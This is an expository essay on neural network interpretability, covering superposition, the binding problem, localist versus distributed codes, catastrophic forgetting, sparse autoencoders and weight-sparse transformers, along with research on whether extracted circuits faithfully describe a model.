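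Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In artificial tasks where they controlled the amount of superposition, superposition alone was enough to make a network vulnerable, and the arrangement of the features made the attacks predictable. They found the same in a vision transformer trained to classify small photographs. Crosstalk is therefore a credible cause of some adversarial examples. It is unlikely to be the only one, because a network with perpendicular features could still rely on a faint texture that an attacker can change without people noticing.

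A dictionary removes some crosstalk from the researchers' readout, but the network still computes with its original activations, so the errors crosstalk causes in the network remain. The dictionary can at most help predict those errors, if the latents' directions show which features overlap.

### The superposition catastrophe

The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described the superposition catastrophe in 1986. Despite the name, it doesn't depend on storing more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer has four units, for red, blue, circle and square, in that order. Adding the patterns for two objects gives:

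red circle + blue square = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue circle + red square = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Every feature here has its own unit, so there is no crosstalk, and a readout correctly detects all four features. But the two scenes produce the same activity. Adding dimensions for the same features or using a more accurate dictionary can't recover the difference between the scenes, because the layer doesn't encode it.

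A dedicated unit for each whole object would solve the problem, and this is one of the localists' main arguments. Bowers applied it to short-term memory. People can repeat two made-up words such as *blip* and *blap*, so they must hold both at once. If each word is a pattern over the same units, the two patterns blend, and many other pairs could have produced the same blend. Knowing the language doesn't help identify the right pair, because neither word is in it.

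### Do networks learn dedicated units to hold several words?

If the argument is right, a network that has to hold several words at once should learn dedicated units without anyone building them in. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) reported this result in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*. Their recurrent network, one whose hidden units also connect to one another, learned dedicated units for letters and words, and learned more of them when it had to hold more words.

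In the follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested whether such a network could also handle new words. The vocabulary had 1,000 possible three-letter "words", each combining one of ten first consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants. (Some "letters", such as *oo*, were pairs.) The network had 30 input units (one per letter), 200 hidden units and 30 output units, plus one extra input unit and one extra output unit to mark the end of a list. It received lists of up to nine words, one word at a time, and had to reproduce them in order.

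The researchers trained the network on either 30 or 300 of the words, and it learned them either in lists or one at a time. They then recorded every hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words. A unit's selectivity for a letter was the smallest difference between its activation for any word with the letter and its activation for any word without it. A unit that scores 1 is a perfect detector, and any unit that scores above 0 meets the strict localist criterion that the AlexNet units failed.

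| Training | Words learned | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Each of the 14 units responded to a different letter. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the last condition produced an average of 12.4 such units, and the other conditions produced none.

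Bowers and colleagues attribute the results to how much guessing helps. With 30 words there are only 435 possible pairs, so a network can often infer which familiar words produced a blend, but this strategy makes it bad at recalling new words. With 300 words there are 44,850 pairs, and too many of them fit the same blend for guessing to work, so the network has to learn another solution.

Neither harder training nor sparseness was the explanation. The researchers made the single-word task harder by reducing the hidden layer from 200 units to as few as 10, which raised the training needed from 30,000 trials to 10 million, but still no unit passed 0.5. A typical word strongly activated 14% of the hidden units in the network with letter units, not much less than the 20% in the network trained on lists of 30 words.

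The researchers deleted each unit with a selectivity above 0.1 in turn and tested recall of single words. Recall of words without the unit's letter was almost unaffected, but recall of words with it failed about 25% of the time, a large effect for one unit out of 200. However, a unit's selectivity did not reliably predict the effect of deleting it. Deleting the most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for the letter *i*, had no effect, while deleting another *i* unit, which scored 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing *i*. The only unit selective for *x* was also dispensable, so some other pattern must have carried the same information.

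Letter units also can't be the whole solution, because they leave the same ambiguity as units for colors and shapes. If the units for *b*, *c*, *a*, *e*, *n* and *p* are all active, the words might be *ban* and *cep* or *bap* and *cen*. Only units for whole words would resolve this. The network did recall its lists, so either the strength of the letter units' activity or the many less selective units must have encoded which letters belonged together. We can't tell which from the deletions, because they tested recall of one word at a time.

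Later work has also cast doubt on the basic finding. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bowers's university, found that increasing the potential for the superposition catastrophe did not increase the number of highly selective units. According to Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, Martin trained a similar recurrent network to give the right outputs for several inputs at once, and no highly selective units appeared. Garagnani adds that neither study tested the hardest case, where a network must combine two things that were never active together during training.

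Having to hold several things at once can therefore lead a network to learn dedicated units, but it doesn't force it to.

### Dedicated units without several items

Networks can also learn dedicated units when they only ever process one thing at a time, so finding such a unit is poor evidence that it exists to prevent ambiguous blends.

In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) first tested feed-forward networks, which don't carry activity from one input to the next. They varied the number and density of random patterns and the size of the hidden layer, and found no unit with a selectivity above 0.3. Grouping random patterns into categories made no difference. Dedicated units appeared only when the inputs were photographs of faces and the network had to produce the same output for several photographs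 of the same person. In an example from *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017), 16 of 500 hidden units each responded selectively to one person.

A likely reason is that photographs of the same person have something in common. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, tested this with artificial 500-bit inputs divided into ten classes. All members of a class shared a block of 50 ones, and their remaining bits were random. Up to about 10% of the hidden units completely separated one class from the others. These units disappeared when the researchers randomly switched off about 40% of the shared block.

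The number of dedicated units also depended on the output layer, falling sharply when that layer had one unit per class instead of a distributed pattern, perhaps because the network no longer needed such units before the output layer. Image classifiers normally have one output unit per class, which may partly explain why Gale and colleagues later found no strictly selective hidden units in AlexNet.

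Dropout, a training method that temporarily removes randomly chosen units, by contrast increased the number of dedicated units when it was heavy. The average was 18 without dropout, 21 when half the hidden units were removed and 74 when 90% were. With 20% dropout, a distributed pattern loses about a fifth of its units every time. A dedicated unit survives four times out of five, and the network can keep duplicates for the times it is removed. This is the reverse of the usual claim that distributed codes cope better with damage.

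Gale and colleagues used a lower standard for these networks than was applied to the recurrent ones, counting any unit with a selectivity above 0.05. These networks were also much simpler than a modern language model. But they show at least three influences on selectivity that are unrelated to holding several items: shared properties, the format of the output and noise.

### Binding with distributed patterns

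A distributed code can also keep objects apart if it doesn't simply add their properties. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a general method. The tensor product of two vectors contains every product of an element of one with an element of the other. To represent a red circle, the network stores the tensor product of the patterns for red and circle. To represent several objects, it adds their tensor products.

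For example, let red be (1, 2), blue (2, 1), circle (1, 1) and square (1, −1). The tensor products need four units, which we can write as a table with two rows and two columns:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Blue square | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **Red circle and blue square** | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Blue circle | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Red square | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Blue circle and red square** | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |

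The two scenes now produce different activity. To find the color of the circle in the first scene, we multiply each row by the pattern for circle, (1, 1), and add up the results. This gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. We then divide by 2, the squared length of the circle pattern, to get (1, 2), the pattern for red. The same steps give (2, 1), the pattern for blue, for the second scene.

No unit in this code stands for an object, a color or a shape. All four units take part in representing every object, so the code is fully distributed. The superposition catastrophe therefore counts against adding up patterns of properties, not against distributed codes in general. Bowers and colleagues accept that distributed models can avoid the problem in other ways, such as storing a list in temporary connection weights or switching rapidly between patterns so that only one is active at a time.

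The main drawback is size, since binding two 1,000-dimensional vectors in this way takes a million units. A network can compress the result into fewer dimensions, but recovery is then only approximate, so crosstalk returns. Recovery in the example is exact only because the patterns for circle and square are perpendicular. Localist codes are a special case in which every color and shape has a single dedicated unit. Each tensor product then also has a single active unit, which gives Thorpe's local code with one unit for "red circle".

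### What a list of latents can leave out

In their survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas raise the "bag of features" problem and illustrate it with a duck perched on a capybara. If a network only adds the features for the two animals, the same vector also represents a capybara perched on a duck. They consider several ways a network might record the difference, each of which would look different in a feature dictionary.

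The simplest is to multiply each object's vector by a different matrix before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the first object and y the second. If A and B are random rotations, the direction for red in the first object is nearly perpendicular to the direction for red in the second. An SAE would probably find both, and a researcher would see two latents for red. The researcher could then tell from the list of active latents which object is red, but only if they knew that the two latents represent the same color in different positions and not two slightly different concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call such latents echo features.

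Echo features could also explain why a direction that detects something isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose each token's vector includes a transformed copy of the previous token's features. A probe might detect toxic language from the copy. But if the next word depends mostly on the current token, removing the copy would do little to make the text less toxic.

Tensor products would create many more directions, because 1,000 features can form a million ordered pairs. A dictionary is likely to contain only the common pairs. An SAE might have latents for "inspiring" and "architecture" but lack one for their combination because it was too rare in the training data.

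Language models may also connect properties to objects through arbitrary labels. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of this in 2023. In their account, part of each token's vector acts as an identifier, and two tokens belong together if their identifiers are similar. For a text about a red circle and a blue square, *red* and *circle* might share one identifier and *blue* and *square* another, and these identifiers could be different in the next text. An SAE learns directions that recur across many texts, and it processes one token at a time, so it may find nothing recognizable in an identifier. The match between two tokens is what connects the property to the object, and no latent on either token represents that match by itself.

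Transformers have an advantage over the older networks here because they keep a separate vector for every token, so they don't have to combine two colored shapes from a sentence into one vector. The difficulty is retrieving the right vector later. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that the models look up an item by its position. In the new experiments, on nine models, this method became unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists. The models also used the content of the paired item and a more direct pointer to the answer.

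Images raise the binding problem in its original form, since colors and shapes can occur anywhere in a scene. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reported in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, bind an object's features using an index based on its location, not its appearance. They traced the models' errors about which properties belonged together to failures of this mechanism. Binding therefore remains a practical problem for deep networks, but those that solve it don't seem to need a unit for every combination of features.

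A dictionary can accurately list the features in each token's vector, but that list isn't enough to explain how a model answers a question about a red circle. Researchers also have to trace which tokens exchange information and what makes them match.

### Why new learning erases old

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a connectionist network could lose what it had learned as soon as it trained on something new. People usually forget more gradually. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a later review, points out that they can learn one thing after another without constantly repeating the earlier ones.

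French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed the overlap between distributed patterns. The reason is easiest to see for a single output that is a weighted sum of hidden activations. One step of training on a new item changes the weights by

Δw = η e h_new,

where η is the learning rate, e is the error on the new item and h_new is its hidden activation vector. The output for an old item, with activation vector h_old, then changes by

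Δw · h_old = η e (h_new · h_old).

The old output changes in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors, so it doesn't change if they are perpendicular. French measured overlap slightly differently, by taking the smaller of the two activations for each unit and averaging over the units. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

His remedy, activation sharpening, makes a few units dominate each pattern. At every training step, the k most active hidden units become a little more active and the others a little less:

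new activation = a + α(1 − a) for the k most active units

new activation = a − αa for the rest

With α = 0.2, a leading unit at 0.6 rises to 0.68, and a non-leading unit at 0.5 falls to 0.4. The network then adjusts its input weights to produce the sharpened pattern next time.

French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught it a twelfth, and then measured how long it took to relearn one of the original eleven.

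| Units sharpened | Training cycles needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |

The best result came from a compromise between a localist and a fully distributed code. Eight hidden units provide only eight patterns with one dominant unit per pattern, too few for the eleven associations, but 28 with two. Using more dominant units creates more patterns than the network needs and makes them overlap more. French suggested using the smallest number of dominant units that gives enough patterns.

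The experiment measured how quickly the network relearned an association, not how well it had retained it. French also expected sharpening to reduce generalization, because it forces information through fewer units, but he had not yet measured the loss. Hinton and colleagues illustrated this trade-off between interference and generalization with their example of apes and onions.

The equation favors perpendicular patterns, not dedicated units as such. In French's network, all activations were between 0 and 1, so two patterns could be perpendicular only if they had no active units in common. In a transformer's residual stream, where values can be negative, two patterns can use all the same coordinates and still be perpendicular. The old argument therefore supports representing unrelated things in directions as close to perpendicular as the layer's size allows.

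An SAE does not prevent this kind of interference, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Finetuning updates still depend on the network's original overlapping activations, not the SAE's sparse ones. After finetuning, the SAE's latents may even stop matching the network's features.

It is less clear whether feature overlap explains what large language models forget during finetuning. Researchers could use a dictionary to help test this, by checking whether a model forgets more of an older task when the features that task needs overlap more with those active in the new training data. But the equation covers only one layer of weights. In a deep network, finetuning also changes the earlier layers, so the activation vector for an old item may change too.

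### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to divide up a network's weights, which brings it closer to the knowledge that catastrophic interference destroys. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a version that improves on a slower method the three had published with other colleagues earlier that year.

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method searches for pieces that the network uses as rarely as possible.

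Suppose a layer's weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). We can divide it into one piece that reads the first input unit and writes (2, 1), and another that reads the second and writes (1, 2). We can also divide it into one piece that reads the sum of the two input units and writes (1.5, 1.5), and another that reads their difference and writes (0.5, −0.5). If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each uses one piece from the first set but both from the second, so the first set better describes how the layer processes them. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second set would be better.

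To find such pieces in a larger network, the method learns to estimate each piece's importance for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, so less important pieces can shrink more. Training penalizes high importance but requires the network's output to stay the same under these random changes, so a piece counts as unimportant only if the network can do without it. The pieces must also add up to the original weights.

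Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms better than the earlier method did. These models were far smaller than the language models on which researchers train SAEs. Parameter decomposition also shares some weaknesses with a dictionary, because the pieces it finds depend on the data and on how strongly training penalizes their use.

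Decomposing a network's weights into simpler parts doesn't prevent forgetting, but it does describe the weights that forgetting changes. In a layer of weights, the update from a single training example is itself one of these simple parts, and it responds to activity along the direction of that example's activations. The update interferes with older knowledge to the extent that older inputs also have activity in that direction. A decomposition could help researchers identify which mechanisms those inputs depend on, and so which ones finetuning is likely to damage.

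## Is an interpretable unit evidence of how the network works?

Localists also preferred dedicated units because people can understand models that have them. If a model has a unit for the word *time*, we can explain how it recognizes that word by pointing to the unit and the letters that feed into it. A distributed network might recognize the word equally well using thousands of weights, none of them specific to *time*. In *Sticking to the manifesto*, his 2000 reply to critics, Page claimed that localist models "have more explanatory value than their distributed counterparts". Cook's *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* went further and concluded that distributed networks contribute little to psychology.

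A psychologist who trains a network to read, but can't say how it does so, has added a second system that nobody understands. This is a reasonable argument for preferring models with interpretable units, but it is about what makes a model useful to a theorist. A supporter of distributed coding can accept it without accepting that the brain has dedicated units. Suppose two models predict people's reading errors equally well, and only one has word units. The model with word units is easier to explain, but that is no reason to think it is more like the brain.

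Page's definition of localist representation requires more than an interpretable unit. In his 2017 paper, he wrote that the unit for a familiar stimulus must be more active than the others, and that this advantage must be "detectable and functionally important". He doubted that recordings could settle whether a brain meets this standard, because researchers would need to record from most of the relevant cells while presenting most of the stimuli they represent. Summary statistics don't help much either. He built his simulated face network to be localist, but it scored 0.85 on an index for which other researchers had taken values above about 0.60 to indicate a "very distributed" code.

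### When the network is the object of study

Researchers avoid many of these obstacles when they study a trained artificial network. They can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, and change any activation or weight. The network is also the thing they want to explain, not a model of something else. They can therefore check a claim that it has, for example, a unit for double quotation marks.

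Researchers still can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ passages of ten tokens. They also can't determine which description of the activations is right just from having every activation.

Researchers who find a network's neurons unreadable can describe its activity with other units, such as dictionary directions, but the description may be readable and still wrong. They can also train a new network to have readable units. Those units exist in that network, but an ordinary network may not work the same way.

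### Do people find directions clearer than neurons?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether changing the units helps people, using 560 participants and the image classifier ResNet50. They chose 80 neurons from layers throughout the network and found a matching direction for each one. To do this, they took the 300 images that most strongly activated the neuron and approximated the layer's activations as

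A ≈ ZDᵀ.

Each row of A is the activation vector for one image. The ten columns of D are directions, and Z contains the strength of each direction in each image's vector. D and Z can't contain negative numbers, which tends to make them sparse. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. This method is non-negative matrix factorization, not an SAE, and ten directions is a tiny dictionary compared with those for language models.

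Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Each person judged either neurons or directions.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to match the categories of the weakly and strongly activating images. Otherwise, a participant might succeed just by noticing that the weakly activating images all showed monkeys. The third experiment added synthetic images generated to activate the neuron or direction.

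| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions | Odds of a correct answer, directions relative to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 1.6 times |
| Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 2.5 times |
| Synthetic images added | 74.1% | 80.0% | 1.5 times |

The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between the features they judged. All three differences were statistically significant, though only narrowly in the original task (p = 0.04). If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it 52% of the time for neurons and 70% of the time for directions in the second experiment.

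The advantage of directions over neurons grew with depth in all three experiments. Directions from deeper layers were easier to recognize, while neurons showed almost no trend. In the network's last block, people's accuracy on neurons fell sharply when the researchers matched the categories, which suggests that people had been relying on the categories there. But the overall difference between the first two experiments wasn't significant.

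In the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues also reported that the classifier relied more on directions than on neurons, because setting a direction to zero lowered the relevant output score more than setting a neuron to zero did. But a direction combines activity from many neurons, so removing it may remove more of the layer's activity. In a revised version, they found no significant difference in importance for ResNet50. The evidence that directions help people is therefore better than the evidence that the network depends on them more than on neurons.

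People can also choose correctly in this task by ruling out the image that looks like the weakly activating ones, without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for neurons but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the neuron detects. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet50 and 54% for a vision transformer. Such elimination could explain the advantage of directions only if it was easier for directions than for neurons, which the control didn't test.

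The researchers therefore designed two tests with no wrong option to eliminate, and used them to compare SAE latents from six vision transformers. People either clicked where they thought a latent would be active in a new image or described what it represented. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labeled photographs.

People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But those latents had the lowest clicking score, and people's descriptions of them agreed least. A feeling of understanding can therefore be misleading, as Hinton and colleagues had warned about local networks. Accurate descriptions aren't enough to show how a network works either, since SAEs trained on random networks can also score well on automatic interpretability tests.

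Across the six models, performance on other tasks didn't correlate with how interpretable their latents were. Six models is a small sample, but the result doesn't support the idea that a more capable network must have more interpretable features.

### How a direction can be both localist and distributed

Colin and colleagues called neurons "local" and dictionary directions "distributed" in their 2024 paper. This is compatible with describing an SAE's latents as a localist code, because the two labels refer to different sets of units. The main Arabic latent, for example, is a single unit of the dictionary, but its direction is a pattern over many of the network's neurons.

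Calling neurons "local" can also mislead, because a polysemantic neuron isn't dedicated to any one thing. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) uses "Local Representation" more carefully, to name the hypothesis that individual neurons correspond to interpretable variables. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their 2024 paper, avoids the problem by comparing "neuron-based" and "dictionary-based" representations.

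If anything, the experiments therefore support Page's view that people understand a system better when each unit of the description stands for one thing. They don't show that people understand distributed codes better than codes that are localist in his sense. But they do count against Cook's claim that theory normally can't interpret distributed codes. Olah pointed out in his Transformer Circuits Thread essay that we can understand a compositional code one component at a time, however many combinations it allows. The practical difficulty is finding the components.

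### Training a network to have readable units

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network's own units readable, which would avoid the need for a dictionary. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, so that about a quarter were nonzero where they applied this limit.

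With so few connections, a neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels. The limit on connections also gives the stream a privileged basis, meaning that it favors some axes over others, which an ordinary transformer's architecture does not do. For example, if a neuron's weights on two channels are (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation changes them to (0.71, 0.71), so the neuron needs two connections instead of one.

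The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The search learned which nodes to keep and fixed every other node at its average activation over the training data. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well.

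The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training set.

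A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as more tokens follow the brackets, so the circuit can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives after 10.

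Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and both the complete model and the extracted circuit did fail. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an extra opening bracket in an earlier comment. The failure on long lists is much better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the circuit let them predict a mistake that someone who knew only the task would have no reason to expect.

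The sparse models were easier to read, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but in their ICML 2026 abstract, the researchers still described going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

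They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to work in parallel, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each stage. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect. Each bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach again leaves open whether the readable units belong to the dense network.

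### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it makes sense to ask how faithful an explanation is to a model. Even if this is right, researchers who search for a small, readable circuit may find one that differs from how the network does the task.

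In a February 2026 replication, a researcher trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked readable, but several further tests suggested that they weren't faithful.

In one test, the researcher took a task in which the model had to complete a sentence with *he* or *she* to match a name, and changed the correct answers to *is* for male names and *when* for female ones. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. There was no reason for the model to have learned this nonsensical rule, so pruning must have created the behavior by deleting selected parts of the model.

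Circuits for sensible tasks could also work differently from the original model. One attention head focused on the person's name in the original model but attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. It succeeded there only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

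The most worrying test involved sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is *him*. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could find the answer by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second method always fails when both people have the same gender. On new sentences of that kind, the original model got 81% right, but many of the circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Running the same search from different random starting points produced circuits with completely different behavior.

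Normalization may contribute to the problem. A transformer rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. If the stream has length 10 and contains a signal of 0.5 for the correct word, the signal makes up 5% of the length. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 1 but keeps the signal, its share rises to 50%. Normalization then magnifies a signal that had little influence in the original model. When the researcher kept the original scaling, the circuits had to be much larger, and they generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

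The replication doesn't refute every circuit Gao and colleagues described. It used different tasks, and it set deleted nodes to zero because that usually gave smaller circuits than using averages. The researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful, and concluded that the flaw was in the pruning method, not in training with sparse weights. The prediction about long lists also still stands, since the complete model made the predicted errors.

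In a comment on the replication, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and recommended deleting random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever subset is missing. Deleting all the outside nodes at once can hide their effects. If two of them contribute 2 and −2 to the output, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it by 2.

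The commenter suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neuron circuits has the same problem. Arora and colleagues, for example, also replaced excluded neurons with averages. But they ranked neurons by their estimated contributions instead of searching directly for a combination that performed well, so their method was less likely to exploit such cancellations.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test. They wrote that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right.

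### What would show that the network uses a unit?

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for decades. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neurons that respond to faces at first seemed to explain how the brain recognizes faces. Experiments that disabled or stimulated these neurons later confirmed that they affect face perception, but did not establish what they compute or how other regions use the result. The paper proposes principles for inferring a mechanism from a readable component.

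A system may contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. To find out whether a network uses the unit that tracks the type of quotation mark, we would change that unit in the complete network and see whether the model closes the string differently.

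Even if removing a unit changes a network's behavior, that doesn't show what the unit does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits. In language models, the opposite problem can occur, because later parts of the model can partly compensate for a deleted attention head, making it look less important than it was.

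Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs and testing predictions that distinguish this account from its rivals. In the string-closing circuit, one neuron supposedly encodes where the string began, and another encodes which quotation mark opened it. If so, reversing the sign of the second neuron should make the model predict the wrong closing mark. Suppressing the first should stop the attention head from attending to the opening mark, which would leave the model's prediction uncertain. If both changes produced the same kind of error, these descriptions of the neurons would probably be wrong. The interventions also test Smith's idea that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it.

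Changing several components together can reveal how they depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of a mouse's brain, its activity recovered soon afterward. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either half could keep the plan and restore it in the other. Similar redundancy might explain why deleting one unit from a network can have no effect, as when Bowers and colleagues deleted the unit most selective for the letter *i*. Deleting that unit together with others that carry the same information would test this explanation.

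The choice of unit is also a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the neural population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. A similar test on a network would exclude an interpretable unit from the analysis, check whether the rest of the layer still represents its feature, and then test whether the network uses that information. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different ways of deleting nodes and different random starting points. The pruning runs that gave conflicting results about Leo and Mia would have failed this check.

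Hu and colleagues don't say how much of this evidence is enough, and they don't expect one study to provide all of it. They also note that a network's general algorithm can stay fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. An interpretable unit can therefore be a working part of one network even if another network uses the same algorithm without that unit.
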